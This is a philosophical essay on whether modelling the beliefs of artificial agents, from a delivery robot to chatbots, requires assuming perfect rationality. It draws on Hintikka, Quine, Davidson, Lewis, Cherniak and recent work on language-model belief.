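# Whether modelling the beliefs of artificial agents requires assuming perfect rationality

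## Belief ascription and the meaning of perfect rationality

Belief ascription means saying that an agent believes something, usually to explain or predict what it does. People ascribe beliefs to one another and to machines, as when they say that a chess program "thinks" its queen is safe or a satnav "thinks" the car is on the wrong road. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to turn the practice into a method. Many of them begin by treating the agent as perfectly rational, roughly as one that draws every conclusion its beliefs support and always takes the best action open to it, though no person or program does this. In *Belief and Bounded Rationality* (2006), the philosopher Mark Jago argued that the assumption is unnecessary "both conceptually and practically". Others hold that nobody could interpret or predict an agent without assuming perfect rationality or something close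 to it.

### Ascribing beliefs to a machine

A delivery robot carries parcels across a town with a canal, usually over a drawbridge. One morning it turns off early and crosses a stone bridge instead, although that route normally takes longer. A shopkeeper explains the detour by saying that the robot wants to deliver its parcel soon and believes the drawbridge is up. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief, since a robot that believed the drawbridge was up but had no errand would have no reason to turn. It also supports the prediction that the robot will go back to its usual route if it gets a message that the drawbridge is down.

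Beliefs and desires in this sense are attitudes to propositions. The robot takes it to be true that the drawbridge is up, and wants it to become true that the parcel is at the door. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes this as the most common philosophical account of belief and notes that philosophers develop it in different ways. Representationalists look for something inside the agent that encodes the proposition, such as an entry in the robot's map, while dispositionalists look at behaviour, such as the robot's readiness to turn off early. The choice of account affects which machines count as having beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which are systems built around a language model that keep their plans and observations as English text, have beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts. It makes an exception for views that require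 an internal constitution more like a human's.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) explained why we might ascribe beliefs to a machine even when we can read its program. He called an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone to understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or to repair it. With a program's complete listing, simulation could in principle yield everything it will do, but the simulation may run a billion times too slowly, and we usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment. No finite number of simulations yields a general statement about its behaviour, either. A repairer can also often diagnose a fault as a false belief before reading any code. If a robot keeps making a detour to avoid a drawbridge on days when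 the bridge is down, the engineer can look for whatever keeps it marked "up" in the robot's map. McCarthy observed that all these reasons come from limits on what we can find out and compute.

He also proposed making ascriptions exact by defining, for a machine of known structure, a predicate B(s, p) that holds when the machine, in state s, believes the sentence p. For the robot, B(s, "the drawbridge is up") might hold whenever a certain map entry has the value 1. McCarthy thought no single definition could cover all machines in all surroundings, so he suggested criteria for whether a proposed B is a "good" notion of belief for a given machine. B is good if the beliefs it assigns agree with our ideas of what that machine would believe, even if those beliefs are false. He ascribed beliefs liberally, even to thermostats.

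The ease with which people ascribe beliefs to a system is weak evidence that it has any. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ELIZA effect, users' tendency to credit a program with understanding based on superficial verbal cues. Such attributions can result largely from the observer's habits of interpretation rather than the system's capacities.

### The parts of perfect rationality

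Perfect rationality combines several demands from different branches of mathematics, and an agent can fail each in a different way. Chater (2025) recounts in *Foundations of Rationality* that logic supplied a theory of inferences that are certain, probability theory a theory of judgements under uncertainty, and rational choice theory a theory of decisions.

| Part | What it demands | A failure |
|---|---|---|
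| Deductive closure | The agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. | The robot believes that the drawbridge goes up whenever a barge passes and that a barge is passing, and never concludes that the drawbridge is up. |
| Consistency | The agent's beliefs could all be true together. | The robot believes the drawbridge is up and also believes it is down. |
| Belief in all logical truths | The agent believes every sentence whose logical form guarantees its truth. | A student in a first-year logic exam marks a long tautology as false. |
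| Probabilistic coherence | The agent's degrees of belief obey the probability axioms. | The robot gives 0.7 to "up" and 0.5 to "down". |
| Updating on evidence | On learning E, the agent moves its degree of belief in H from P(H) to P(H given E). | A source the robot rates as reliable reports "down", and the robot keeps its 0.7 for "up". |
| Choosing the best action | The agent takes the action with the highest expected value, given its beliefs and desires. | The robot is 90% sure the drawbridge is up, wants only to be quick, and heads for it anyway. |

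For the last row, suppose the stone bridge route takes 20 minutes, and the drawbridge route takes 10 minutes if the drawbridge is down and 40 if it is up. With a probability of 0.9 for "up", the drawbridge route takes 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 37 minutes on average, so the detour over the stone bridge is better. The detour is better whenever the probability of "up" is above one third.

The demands overlap. A logical truth follows from any premises or from none, so an agent whose beliefs are closed under logical consequence believes every logical truth. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so if such an agent believes a single contradiction, it believes everything. The probability axioms apply logical constraints to degrees of belief by requiring that every logical truth have a probability of 1 and that a consequence be at least as probable as the claim that entails it.

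An agent's degrees of belief can obey the probability axioms even though its yes-or-no beliefs are not deductively closed. Suppose an agent counts as believing a claim exactly when it assigns the claim a probability of at least 0.9. If it assigns 0.95 to each of ten independent claims, it believes each one. But it assigns only about 0.6 to their conjunction, so it does not believe that all ten are true. Anyone who defines perfect rationality as requiring both probabilistic coherence and deductive closure must therefore explain how degrees of belief relate to yes-or-no beliefs.

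Real agents miss the standard by a long way. Chater describes ever-growing catalogues of experiments in which people violate the principles of logic, probability and rational choice. Even checking for consistency is beyond any physical agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak for someone with only 140 logically independent beliefs, which gives about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases to check, some 20 billion years' work for an ultra-fast supercomputer. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The large figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways of assigning true or false to all 140.)

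### Hintikka's possible-worlds model

The best-known formal model of belief, which Jaakko Hintikka set out in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), assumes the logical part of this ideal. In this model, to believe something is to rule out the possibilities in which it is false. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, illustrates this with the weather. Someone who does not know whether it is raining considers both a wet situation and a dry one possible, and looking out of the window rules out one of them. Hintikka himself worked with partial descriptions of worlds, which he called "model sets". He later complained that the phrase "possible worlds" was a symptom of "intellectual megalomania", but it remained in use.

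In the form that logicians now use, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) lays out in detail, a model has three components: a set W of possible worlds, a relation R that links each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there, and a valuation V that fixes which basic sentences are true in which worlds. Writing Bφ for "the agent believes that φ", the rule for belief is:

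Bφ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world w′ such that wRw′.

Let p be "the drawbridge is up" and q "the customer is at home". These two sentences give four possible worlds: both true, only p true, only q true, neither true. The robot has heard that the drawbridge is up but nothing about the customer, so it considers possible only the two worlds in which p is true. It therefore believes p. It believes neither q nor its negation, because q is true in one of those worlds and false in the other. If the drawbridge is down, the robot's belief is false, and the actual world is not among those it considers possible. The model allows this for belief, but for knowledge, logicians add the condition that the actual world is always among the worlds considered possible.

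The trouble, which philosophers call logical omniscience, follows in four steps.

1. Suppose the agent believes φ₁, …, φₙ at w. By the rule for belief, all of them are true in every world the agent considers possible at w.
2. Suppose ψ follows logically from φ₁, …, φₙ. Then there is no possible world in which they are all true and ψ is false.
3. So ψ is true in every world the agent considers possible at w.
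4. By the rule for belief again, the agent believes ψ.

The argument holds however many premises there are and however hard the proof is. If the distances in the robot's map determine the shortest round through two hundred addresses, the robot in the model believes that this round is the shortest before it computes anything. With no premises, the same steps show that it believes every logical truth. The result can also be derived axiomatically. The logic lets us put B in front of anything provable, so if φ → ψ is provable, B(φ → ψ) is too. Axiom K, B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ), then gives Bφ → Bψ, which means that a robot that believes φ also believes ψ.

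The basic model guarantees consistent beliefs only with one more assumption, although Jago's *Belief and Bounded Rationality* lists consistency among the things that the framework forces on an agent. If an agent considers no world possible, every sentence is vacuously true in all the worlds it considers possible, so it believes every sentence, including contradictions. Logicians who want consistency require R to lead from each world to at least one world, which corresponds to the axiom ¬B(φ ∧ ¬φ). Even with that axiom, the model covers only the first three rows of the table, because it does not represent probability or action.

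Hintikka wrote in 1962 that someone who knows p may not know q, even if p entails q, because he may fail to notice the entailment. He took the logic to describe which statements about knowledge are defensible, rather than everyday knowledge. If someone knows p but denies knowing q, and an argument he would accept leads from p to q, his denial is "indefensible" because he could not persist in it once he had seen the argument.

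Jago finds this answer either false or empty. Some entailments in the logic involve sentences too long for anyone to parse, and no agent would accept an argument it cannot read. Conversely, almost everyone accepts without argument that nothing is both red all over and green all over, yet the logic does not count this as something everyone knows, because it is not a logical truth. The definition can be repaired by dropping the agent's acceptance and requiring only a logical proof of q from p. But then "indefensible" just means that q is provable from p, which gives no reason to think that the logic is about knowledge.

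Hintikka (1989) himself called the assumption that everyone knows all the consequences of what he knows "obviously mistaken". The step open to revision is the requirement that every world the agent considers possible be logically possible, and much of the later work on logics of belief starts by revising it. The problem is still being discussed. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes a solution as balancing the idealisation in a model against the logical capabilities of its agents.

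### Three questions and three strengths

"Belief requires rationality" can mean at least three things. It may be a claim about *having* beliefs, that a robot whose states did not fit together rationally would have none, whether or not anyone was watching. It may be a claim about *ascribing* beliefs, that a shopkeeper who sees the robot take a detour could not infer what it believes about the drawbridge without assuming that it acts sensibly. Or it may be a claim about *predicting* from beliefs, that a forecast of the robot's next turn will be accurate only if it treats the robot as rational. An account of what beliefs are bears on the first claim, the interpreter's method on the second, and a count of correct forecasts on the third.

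The three do not always occur together in ordinary cases. Users of ELIZA ascribed understanding to a program that on most accounts had none. The robot may have a map entry that amounts to a belief although nobody has ascribed that belief to it. An engineer with McCarthy's complete listing and a fast enough computer could predict the robot's behaviour without mentioning beliefs. An assumption of rationality can be false of a machine and still lead to correct predictions. If the robot merely follows a fixed rule to turn left whenever a certain map entry is 1, a forecaster who imagines it weighing up journey times will still correctly predict the detour.

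Philosophers often run together having beliefs, being ascribed them, and being predictable on the basis of them, sometimes on purpose. Interpretationism makes the first depend on the other two, since it holds that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be well interpreted or well predicted as having them. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes a strong version from Daniel Dennett, for whom anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" as a holder of beliefs and desires is by definition an intentional system, meaning that it has those states. List expects many people to find this too interpretivist, because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. Chater moves between the questions more quickly. He writes that theorists typically treat rationality as a prerequisite for interpreting behaviour as the product of mental states, and that to attribute a belief is already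 to expect the agent to act rationally on it. The first claim is about ascription and the second ties ascription to prediction, but neither settles what it takes to have a belief.

The assumption can also be stronger or weaker. In its perfect form, the agent always meets every demand in the table. A weaker form requires only some rationality: the agent draws a fair number of the inferences available to it, avoids the more obvious contradictions and mostly acts in ways that serve its desires. The weakest position requires no rationality at all, so a stored sentence might count as a belief whatever the agent did with it. A philosopher may choose a different strength for each question and hold, for instance, that having beliefs requires no rationality, that ascribing them requires some, and that it is best to start from perfect rationality when predicting what an agent will do.

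Jago (2006) denies only that modelling an agent's beliefs requires assuming perfect rationality. By "conceptually", he means that one can give a genuine account of what an agent believes without modelling it as a perfect reasoner. By "practically", he means that the resulting formal models are as useful to logicians as the standard ones and more accurate for agents with limited resources. His account builds beliefs from what an agent assents to and observes, and it still assumes that an agent with the resources to reason will use them more or less rationally. Someone could accept all of this and still hold that a system with no rationality at all has no beliefs.

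## The argument that having beliefs requires being rational

The philosophers W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and David Lewis gave the main arguments that a system needs some rationality to have beliefs at all. They imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an untranslated language and has to work out what he means and thinks. All three held that she must take him to be largely reasonable. Davidson also concluded that if she could not interpret him that way, he would have no beliefs.

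### Translation and the principle of charity

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine described what he called radical translation, in which a linguist studies a language with no known relatives and no bilingual speakers. She can observe only what happens around the speakers and whether they assent to or dissent from the sentences she tries on them. To find the word for "not", she looks for an expression that turns any short sentence the speakers accept into one they reject, and the reverse. To find the word for "and", she looks for an expression that joins short sentences into compounds the speakers accept exactly when they accept both parts.

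Suppose another visitor reports that these people have a "prelogical" mentality, because they calmly assert a sentence that he translates as "It is raining and it is not raining". His own evidence undermines the report, because if the speakers accept both a sentence and what he takes to be its negation, the word he translates as "not" fails the test for meaning "not". They more probably mean that it is raining but not heavily. Quine's general maxim was that, beyond a certain point, a speaker's silliness is less likely than a bad translation. He connected it with the "principle of charity", a phrase he took from the philosopher Neil Wilson, who had proposed in 1959 that a name refers to whatever makes as many of the speaker's statements true as possible.

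Quine's argument supports consistency in simple cases, but not deductive closure. He restricted his tests to short sentences because people get mixed up by long ones. If a speaker accepts a contradiction spread over forty clauses, the linguist has no reason to reconsider which of the speaker's words means "not". In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), Quine held that every logical truth is either obvious or can be reached from obvious truths by individually obvious steps. But a speaker who would accept any one of those steps may never take them all.

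### Davidson on how beliefs get their content

Davidson extended charity from logical words to everything a speaker says. His example in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) is Kurt, who says "Es regnet". An interpreter can often tell that Kurt holds this sentence true before she knows what it means. But Kurt holds it true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and she knows neither. A single utterance, made while Kurt is looking out at the rain, therefore fits two accounts. The sentence could mean that it is raining, and Kurt believes that it is raining, or it could mean that it is snowing, and Kurt mistakenly believes that it is snowing.

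Davidson's solution was to hold belief constant while solving for meaning. The interpreter assumes that Kurt and his neighbours are mostly right about what is plainly in view. She notices that they tend to hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining near them, and takes that to be the condition under which the sentence is true. Davidson had her begin with logic, looking for the words that behave like "not", "every" and "is the same as", and then move on to sentences such as "Es regnet", which speakers accept or reject depending on their surroundings. She leaves until last the sentences that speakers accept regardless of their surroundings, or that they dispute among themselves.

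This method requires charity whatever the interpreter's opinion of Kurt, because if his beliefs could be wrong in any way, any meaning would fit any utterance, and the interpreter could learn nothing from listening to him. Davidson concluded that we have no reason to count a creature as having beliefs unless we can interpret its behaviour as revealing beliefs "largely consistent and true by our own standards".

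The argument so far concerns what an interpreter can find out, but Davidson also had an argument about belief itself, starting from how a belief gets its content. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) he observed that someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded must believe that a gun is a weapon, that it is a fairly durable physical object, and much else. He declined to list the required beliefs because no particular one seemed essential, but he thought there had to be very many and that they had to interlock.

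Suppose an engineer says that a certain map entry in the delivery robot is its belief that the drawbridge is up. She then finds that the robot plans routes over the drawbridge when the entry is on. That could be a fault in the route planner, and the entry might still be a belief about the drawbridge. But she also finds that news from the bridge-keeper never changes the entry, that the entry has no effect on how long the robot expects a journey to take, and that it goes on and off with the battery level. Now only the engineer's label connects the entry with the drawbridge or with being up, so the entry is not a belief about the drawbridge, not even a very foolish one.

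*Incoherence and Irrationality* (Davidson, 1985) discusses agents who are plainly irrational. Davidson treated irrationality as a conflict among an agent's own attitudes, as when a man judges that it would be best, all things considered, to stop drinking but pours another glass. A stone cannot be irrational in this sense because it has no attitudes. Davidson argued that anyone who has beliefs and intentions is already committed to some basic principles, including being consistent, considering all the available evidence, and acting on one's judgement of what is best. When people violate these principles, as they often do, they go against their own commitments.

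### The background argument

Davidson's points together form what philosophers call the background argument, according to which an interpreter can ascribe irrational beliefs only against a background of mostly rational ones.

1. Every belief is a belief that something in particular is so, and to ascribe one, an interpreter must say what.
2. A belief is the belief that p, rather than the belief that q, because of its connections with the agent's other beliefs, with evidence and with action.
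3. These connections are rational ones. Evidence for p tends to produce the belief that p, which tends to lead the agent to what follows from p and to actions that make sense if p is true.
4. A belief is irrational when some of these connections fail.
5. So an interpreter can identify an irrational belief only if enough of its other connections hold.
6. Those connections lead to further beliefs, which she can identify only in the same way.
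7. So she can ascribe irrational beliefs to an agent only if its beliefs are for the most part rational.

Lewis wrote in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but we can easily say what they were. Lewis knew what streets and railways are and could find his way about the town, and each of the three beliefs guided him sensibly on some occasions. He explained that his beliefs had been in separate fragments, which guided him in different situations. If he had also believed that Nassau Street was a number, that railways were edible and that "parallel" described colours, it would no longer be clear that any of his beliefs were about the direction of a street.

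The last step is the weakest, because premises 5 and 6 establish only that *enough* connections must hold, while the conclusion requires *most* of the agent's beliefs to be rational. Beliefs can't be counted, so it is hard to say what "most" means, and enough order in one part of an agent's beliefs might conceivably make it possible to identify a large disorder elsewhere. The argument also depends heavily on premise 3, and critics reply that something other than rationality can make an agent intelligible. Lisa Bortolotti has argued that interpreters do ascribe beliefs to people who are badly irrational, and Stephen Stich objected to Dennett that we understand others by their likeness to ourselves.

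As I have stated it, the argument is about ascribing beliefs, and a further step is needed to reach a conclusion about having them. 

Davidson supplied that step by holding that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about someone's beliefs is all there is to learn about them. Premises 2 and 3 offer an alternative that doesn't need an interpreter. If a state gets its content from its rational connections, then a state without such connections has no content, whether or not anyone is trying to interpret it.

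### Lewis's constraints on beliefs, desires and meanings

Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), a response to Davidson, starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asks how they determine what he believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis answered with a set of constraints that the three must satisfy together. Two of them concern rationality:

- **Charity.** Karl believes what he ought to believe, and desires what he ought to desire, given his life history of evidence and training.
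- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.

The others connect these attitudes with Karl's language. He is generally truthful, his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, the meanings of his sentences depend in a simple way on the meanings of their parts, and his beliefs are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Davidson's principle of charity has the interpreter look for beliefs that are largely true. Lewis's allows for honest error, because his interpreter looks for the beliefs that the person's evidence supports. If everyone has lied to Karl about the date, he ought to get it wrong.

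The robot's detour shows how the constraints work together. If the robot wants only to be quick and turns off towards the stone bridge, Rationalization implies that its degree of belief in "up" is at least one third, since below that the detour would be slower on average. Charity narrows this range, because the robot received a message from the bridge-keeper a minute earlier that the drawbridge was up and so ought to be nearly certain of it. Charity also counts against the suggestion that the robot believes the drawbridge is down and wants to be late, though rival pairs of beliefs and desires that fit the same behaviour are not always as easy to exclude.

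Of all these arguments, Lewis's comes closest to demanding perfection. He spelled out Rationalization in the terms of decision theory: among the things Karl could do at a given time, what he actually does must have the highest expected utility by his own beliefs and desires. In symbols, if P gives Karl's degrees of belief in the possible states of the world and U the value he puts on each outcome, he must choose an action a that maximises

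EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s).

Read strictly, this rules out even one poor choice. Using P also requires the agent to satisfy the probability axioms, and so to be certain of every logical truth.

Lewis read it less strictly. He looked for the assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings that best satisfies all the constraints together, and recognised that the best one available is sometimes a compromise. In other work he held that our words for mental states name whatever comes close enough to playing the roles that common sense gives them. On that view, Karl has beliefs if some assignment fits him well enough, even if none fits perfectly.

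Later interpretationists have kept this structure but changed which facts ground the correct interpretation. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, calls these "base facts" and adds to them how pleasant or unpleasant an agent's experiences feel. He does this to explain how one person's desires can be stronger than another's, which is hard to explain from an agent's choices alone.

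### Perfection as a standard that no agent meets

None of these arguments shows that an agent with beliefs must be perfectly rational. An interpreter can recognise the muddle in Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street only if the rest of his beliefs about Princeton are mostly in order, but those can contain other muddles. Chater similarly requires only that what people say follow a justifiable pattern of reasoning "at least to some degree".

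Yet Davidson and Lewis both measured agents against norms that require complete consistency and the best action, without exception. Davidson explained this in *Mental Events* (1970) by comparing it to measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. A surveyor whose readings violate this rule blames the ruler, or a rod that expanded in the sun. The rule has no exceptions, but if her readings violated it constantly, she would have to stop speaking of lengths. In the same way, Davidson thought, we can assign beliefs and preferences to an agent only within a theory that treats them as rationally ordered.

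The comparison between length and preference is imperfect. Rod A can measure longer than B, B longer than C and C longer than A only through a measuring error or a change in the rods, but if a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, the fault may well lie in the person. So in psychology, a rule that excludes all such circles idealises people as well as the measurement of them.

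A standard of perfect rationality can still pick out the right interpretation of an imperfect agent. Suppose an engineer has watched the robot for twenty mornings and has two theories about what a certain map entry means. If it means that the drawbridge is up, the robot took the best route on eighteen mornings. If it means that the customer is out, the robot did the best thing on eleven. She adopts the drawbridge theory and counts the other two mornings as mistakes, which she can then investigate. If she had used a looser standard and counted any route as sensible when the parcel arrived within the hour, both theories would have scored twenty out of twenty and she could not have chosen between them.

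However, we would misinterpret agents if we applied some parts of the ideal in full. Chess is a finite game, so its rules settle which player, if either, can force a win from any position. An agent who knew the rules and whose beliefs were deductively closed would therefore know the result of best play from every position. Suppose a club player wants to win but loses from a position that she could have won. If we insisted on deductive closure, we would have to say that she did not know the rules or did not want to win, and both are plainly false. An interpreter has to allow that she could not have calculated the winning line in time. Almost every consequence of the rules is beyond her in this way, so an interpreter who kept the perfect standard would have to excuse nearly all her failures to see what follows, not just occasional slips. For deductive closure, at least, it seems better to change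 the standard to what the agent could be expected to work out.

### The interpretationist case for chatbots

The same ideas now appear in arguments about whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have beliefs. Most of these arguments rest on interpretationism, which ties having beliefs to being well interpreted. *AI Wellbeing* reports the philosopher William Child's distinction between two forms of this view. On the constitutive form, having a belief consists in being suitably interpretable as having it. The non-constitutive form is only the claim that a thing has a belief exactly when it is suitably interpretable as having it. Either form turns a condition on good interpretation into a condition on having beliefs, but only the constitutive form is meant to explain why.

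On Lederman and Mahowald's version of the view, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances for which it makes predictions, and how easily we can derive them. The theory that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, since we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. If we explain a friend's trip to a café by her desire for coffee, we can also predict that she will want less coffee after several cups and more the next day. Atomic physics would be more accurate about the friend, but nobody could use it to predict her next order.

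These criteria also explain how interpreters can be wrong. A user might be sure after talking to ELIZA that it has beliefs, but Lederman and Mahowald point out that a description of ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its behaviour better, including its blunders. According to *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett similarly requires that talk of beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

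Lederman and Mahowald's definition does not include rationality, but their main example depends on it. A user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model answers that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could predict these answers from the hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history only if we also assumed that it draws the ordinary conclusions from that belief and answers accordingly.

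The example also allows for error. Suppose the model adds, with no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. The belief is unfounded, but ascribing it still helps explain the model's output if the model goes on to write that Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu contradicted one another wildly, ascribing beliefs about Lu to it would at some point stop explaining anything. If it answered every question on every subject that way, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs. This argument from explanatory value reaches the same conclusion as Davidson's.

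Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman make rationality part of the definition of having beliefs in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Smolin and Wilder quote their thesis in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). It says that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this definition, a system has no beliefs if no such supposition predicts its actions sufficiently well, even if its sentences resemble a believer's.

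The strength of the requirement depends on how we read "rational" and "sufficiently well" in the thesis. If "rational" means perfectly rational, the hypothesis is false of every known system, but a false hypothesis can still predict "sufficiently well", as the drawbridge theory did on eighteen mornings out of twenty. If "rational" means something weaker, we can ask for more accurate predictions and may end up ascribing beliefs to much the same systems. The system does not have to be perfectly rational in either case. Perfect rationality can only be part of the hypothesis, as it is for Davidson and Lewis.

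Smolin and Wilder's own test of language models shows how little rationality such a hypothesis may need. For a choice between two actions, they suppose that a model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, that some claim is true, and that the probability of its taking the action that suits that claim follows the rule

logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(z), with β greater than 0,

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The positive β means that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The model may still act wrongly, and often. As β grows, its behaviour comes closer to a perfect decision-maker's, who never acts when z is below some threshold and always acts when z is above it. Perfect choice is the limit of a family of hypotheses, most of which allow mistakes.

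In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein also uses the idea of a minimum level of coherence to raise doubts about language models. He argues that the way these systems produce text guarantees incoherence. A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, then picks either the most probable word or one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 as the answer to "Is A true?", 0.4 for "Is B true?" and 0.8 for "Is A or B true?". These probabilities are coherent if A and B exclude each other. But a model that always picks the more probable word will answer no, no and yes, denying both A and B but affirming that one of them is true. If it draws its answers at random in three separate conversations, they will contradict one another about 42% of the time. Goldstein extends the argument to choices, concluding that a model will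 prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and so accept a series of trades that is sure to lose it money.

He suggests that this may make language models less coherent than belief requires. The arithmetic supports that only for claims a model is unsure about. If A and B are independent and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, and so gives "A or B" 0.9999, its separate answers conflict only about twice in ten thousand. Every human believer also falls short of ideal rationality, so on Davidson's view or Lewis's, falling short cannot by itself rule out belief.

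The argument also depends on what is supposed to have the beliefs. Goldstein's results mainly concern a model that answers related questions in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text from which it computes the next, so it can stay consistent with them. He therefore distinguishes the model from the agent that may exist for the length of a single conversation, and allows that his argument may not apply to that agent. The abstract of the interpretationist guide on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, likewise identifies the subject of a chatbot's psychology as the "instance agent", which begins anew with each conversation. On this view, two instances that contradict each other about Lu would be no more irrational than two people who disagree.

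## The argument that belief needs little or no rationality

Every believer makes mistakes in reasoning, so an account of belief has to say how bad an agent's reasoning can get before the agent stops having beliefs. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, criticized two extreme answers. Some philosophers required only that the agent be willing to affirm certain sentences, while others required perfect rationality, usually without saying so. He proposed a condition in between. Other critics went further and denied that interpreters look for rationality at all when they ascribe beliefs.

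### Cherniak's minimal condition

Cherniak used the name "assent theory" for the view that an agent believes exactly the statements it would affirm. Suppose a man who lives below a dam affirms that the dam will break if it rains, and also that it is raining. On the assent theory, he has both beliefs even if he would never infer that the dam will break. So the theory gives us no reason to expect him to run, or to do anything except affirm the two statements when asked. Cherniak concluded that a theory of belief that requires no rationality predicts almost nothing.

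The opposite theory requires an agent to take every "apparently appropriate" action, meaning every action that, according to its beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires. No agent with limited time and memory can do that. Cherniak's minimal condition is that the agent would attempt at least some of these actions. He derived a matching condition on inference, that the agent would make at least some of the sound inferences from its beliefs that seem to it likely to help in deciding what to do.

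The condition on inference requires an agent to be able to choose useful inferences and carry them out. Someone who spent the day deducing "it is raining and it is raining" from "it is raining", then adding a third copy and a fourth, would make no logical error. Cherniak denied that such an agent could have beliefs, because it would never reach a conclusion it could act on. He also had to exclude agents that do the right thing by luck. A robot that chose its turns by tossing a coin would eventually take some of the actions appropriate to any beliefs we ascribed to it. So an agent must also avoid enough of the actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires.

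The same argument applies to consistency. An agent must be disposed to remove some of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs, but it need not remove them all. If its beliefs could be inconsistent without limit, it might also hold the opposite of any belief we ascribed to it and act on that instead, so we could never predict what it would do.

Cherniak distinguished all this from what an agent *ought* to infer. He thought a sensible agent ought to make every useful inference it feasibly can. But people forget things and are careless, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. We can apply the resulting five standards to the delivery robot.

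| Standard | Inferences the agent must make | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Assent theory | None | Report that a barge is passing and that the drawbridge goes up for barges. It may still head for the drawbridge every time. |
| Minimal condition | Some of the useful ones | Conclude often enough that the drawbridge is up. It may sometimes miss this. |
| What the agent ought to infer | All the useful ones that are feasible | Always draw that conclusion when it affects the route. It need not find the shortest round through two hundred addresses. |
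| Ideal inference | All the useful ones, however hard | Find the shortest round as well. |
| Deductive closure | All of them, useful or not | Believe also that a barge is passing and a barge is passing, and so on without end. |

### Why the ideal condition fails

If only ideally rational agents have beliefs, then no person has any, and every sentence that ascribes a belief to a person is false. A philosopher who wants to keep using these sentences can call them fictions that help us predict people. Cherniak thought the ideal had led Dennett in this way to treat beliefs as convenient devices for prediction. If belief requires less than ideal rationality, a sentence such as "she believes the bridge is up" can be true.

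The dilemma applies only to those who make perfect rationality a condition of having beliefs. It does not apply to Lewis, because his Karl has whatever beliefs fit him best, and the fit can be imperfect. But anyone who takes Lewis's position still has to explain why perfect rationality is the right standard for measuring the fit. Economists often compare the perfectly rational agent with the ideal gas, a model of molecules as tiny elastic spheres that real gases resemble fairly closely. Cherniak thought a better comparison was often phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Many people accepted the axioms of number theory and badly wanted to know whether the conjecture followed from them, but none of them could find out. Carelessness was not the reason they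 failed, and a theory that predicted their success would not have been even roughly right about them.

Checking for consistency is just as infeasible, as Cherniak's calculation for 140 beliefs shows. He counted the rows of a truth table, which has 2ⁿ rows for *n* basic sentences, so each further sentence doubles the work. At a billion rows a second, a table for 30 sentences takes about a second and one for 90 takes about 39 billion years. The agent can stop at the first row that makes all the beliefs true, but if the beliefs are inconsistent, it has to check every row. Better methods skip most of the rows and can often handle thousands of sentences, but no known method is fast in every case. For beliefs that contain "every" and "some", Alonzo Church's 1936 results imply that no procedure can always give the right answer.

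Cherniak added that a limited agent would be foolish even to try to meet the ideal. For example, a man who stayed below the dam to check his beliefs about trumpets for hidden contradictions would drown.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett asked what could guide the choice of any standard of rationality lower than perfection. He compared allowing a set level of error to adding a rule to chess that a game is legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves. Cherniak answered that the psychology of the particular agent guides the choice. People have a rough idea of which inferences others find hard, and they expect others to make the easy ones. They also know that a person can recall only some of his beliefs at once. If a man is thinking both that he is playing the trumpet and that playing it will anger his landlord, he will almost certainly conclude that the landlord will be angry.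 If he hasn't thought about the landlord all day, failing to draw that conclusion is an ordinary lapse.

From this we can tell which failures count most heavily against an agent, but not how many would rule out belief. Cherniak accepted that, because he thought that having a belief requires making some of a cluster of inferences, but no particular one, except perhaps a few very obvious ones. Vague concepts can still be useful. We can warn someone off a fragile antique chair without knowing what weight would break it.

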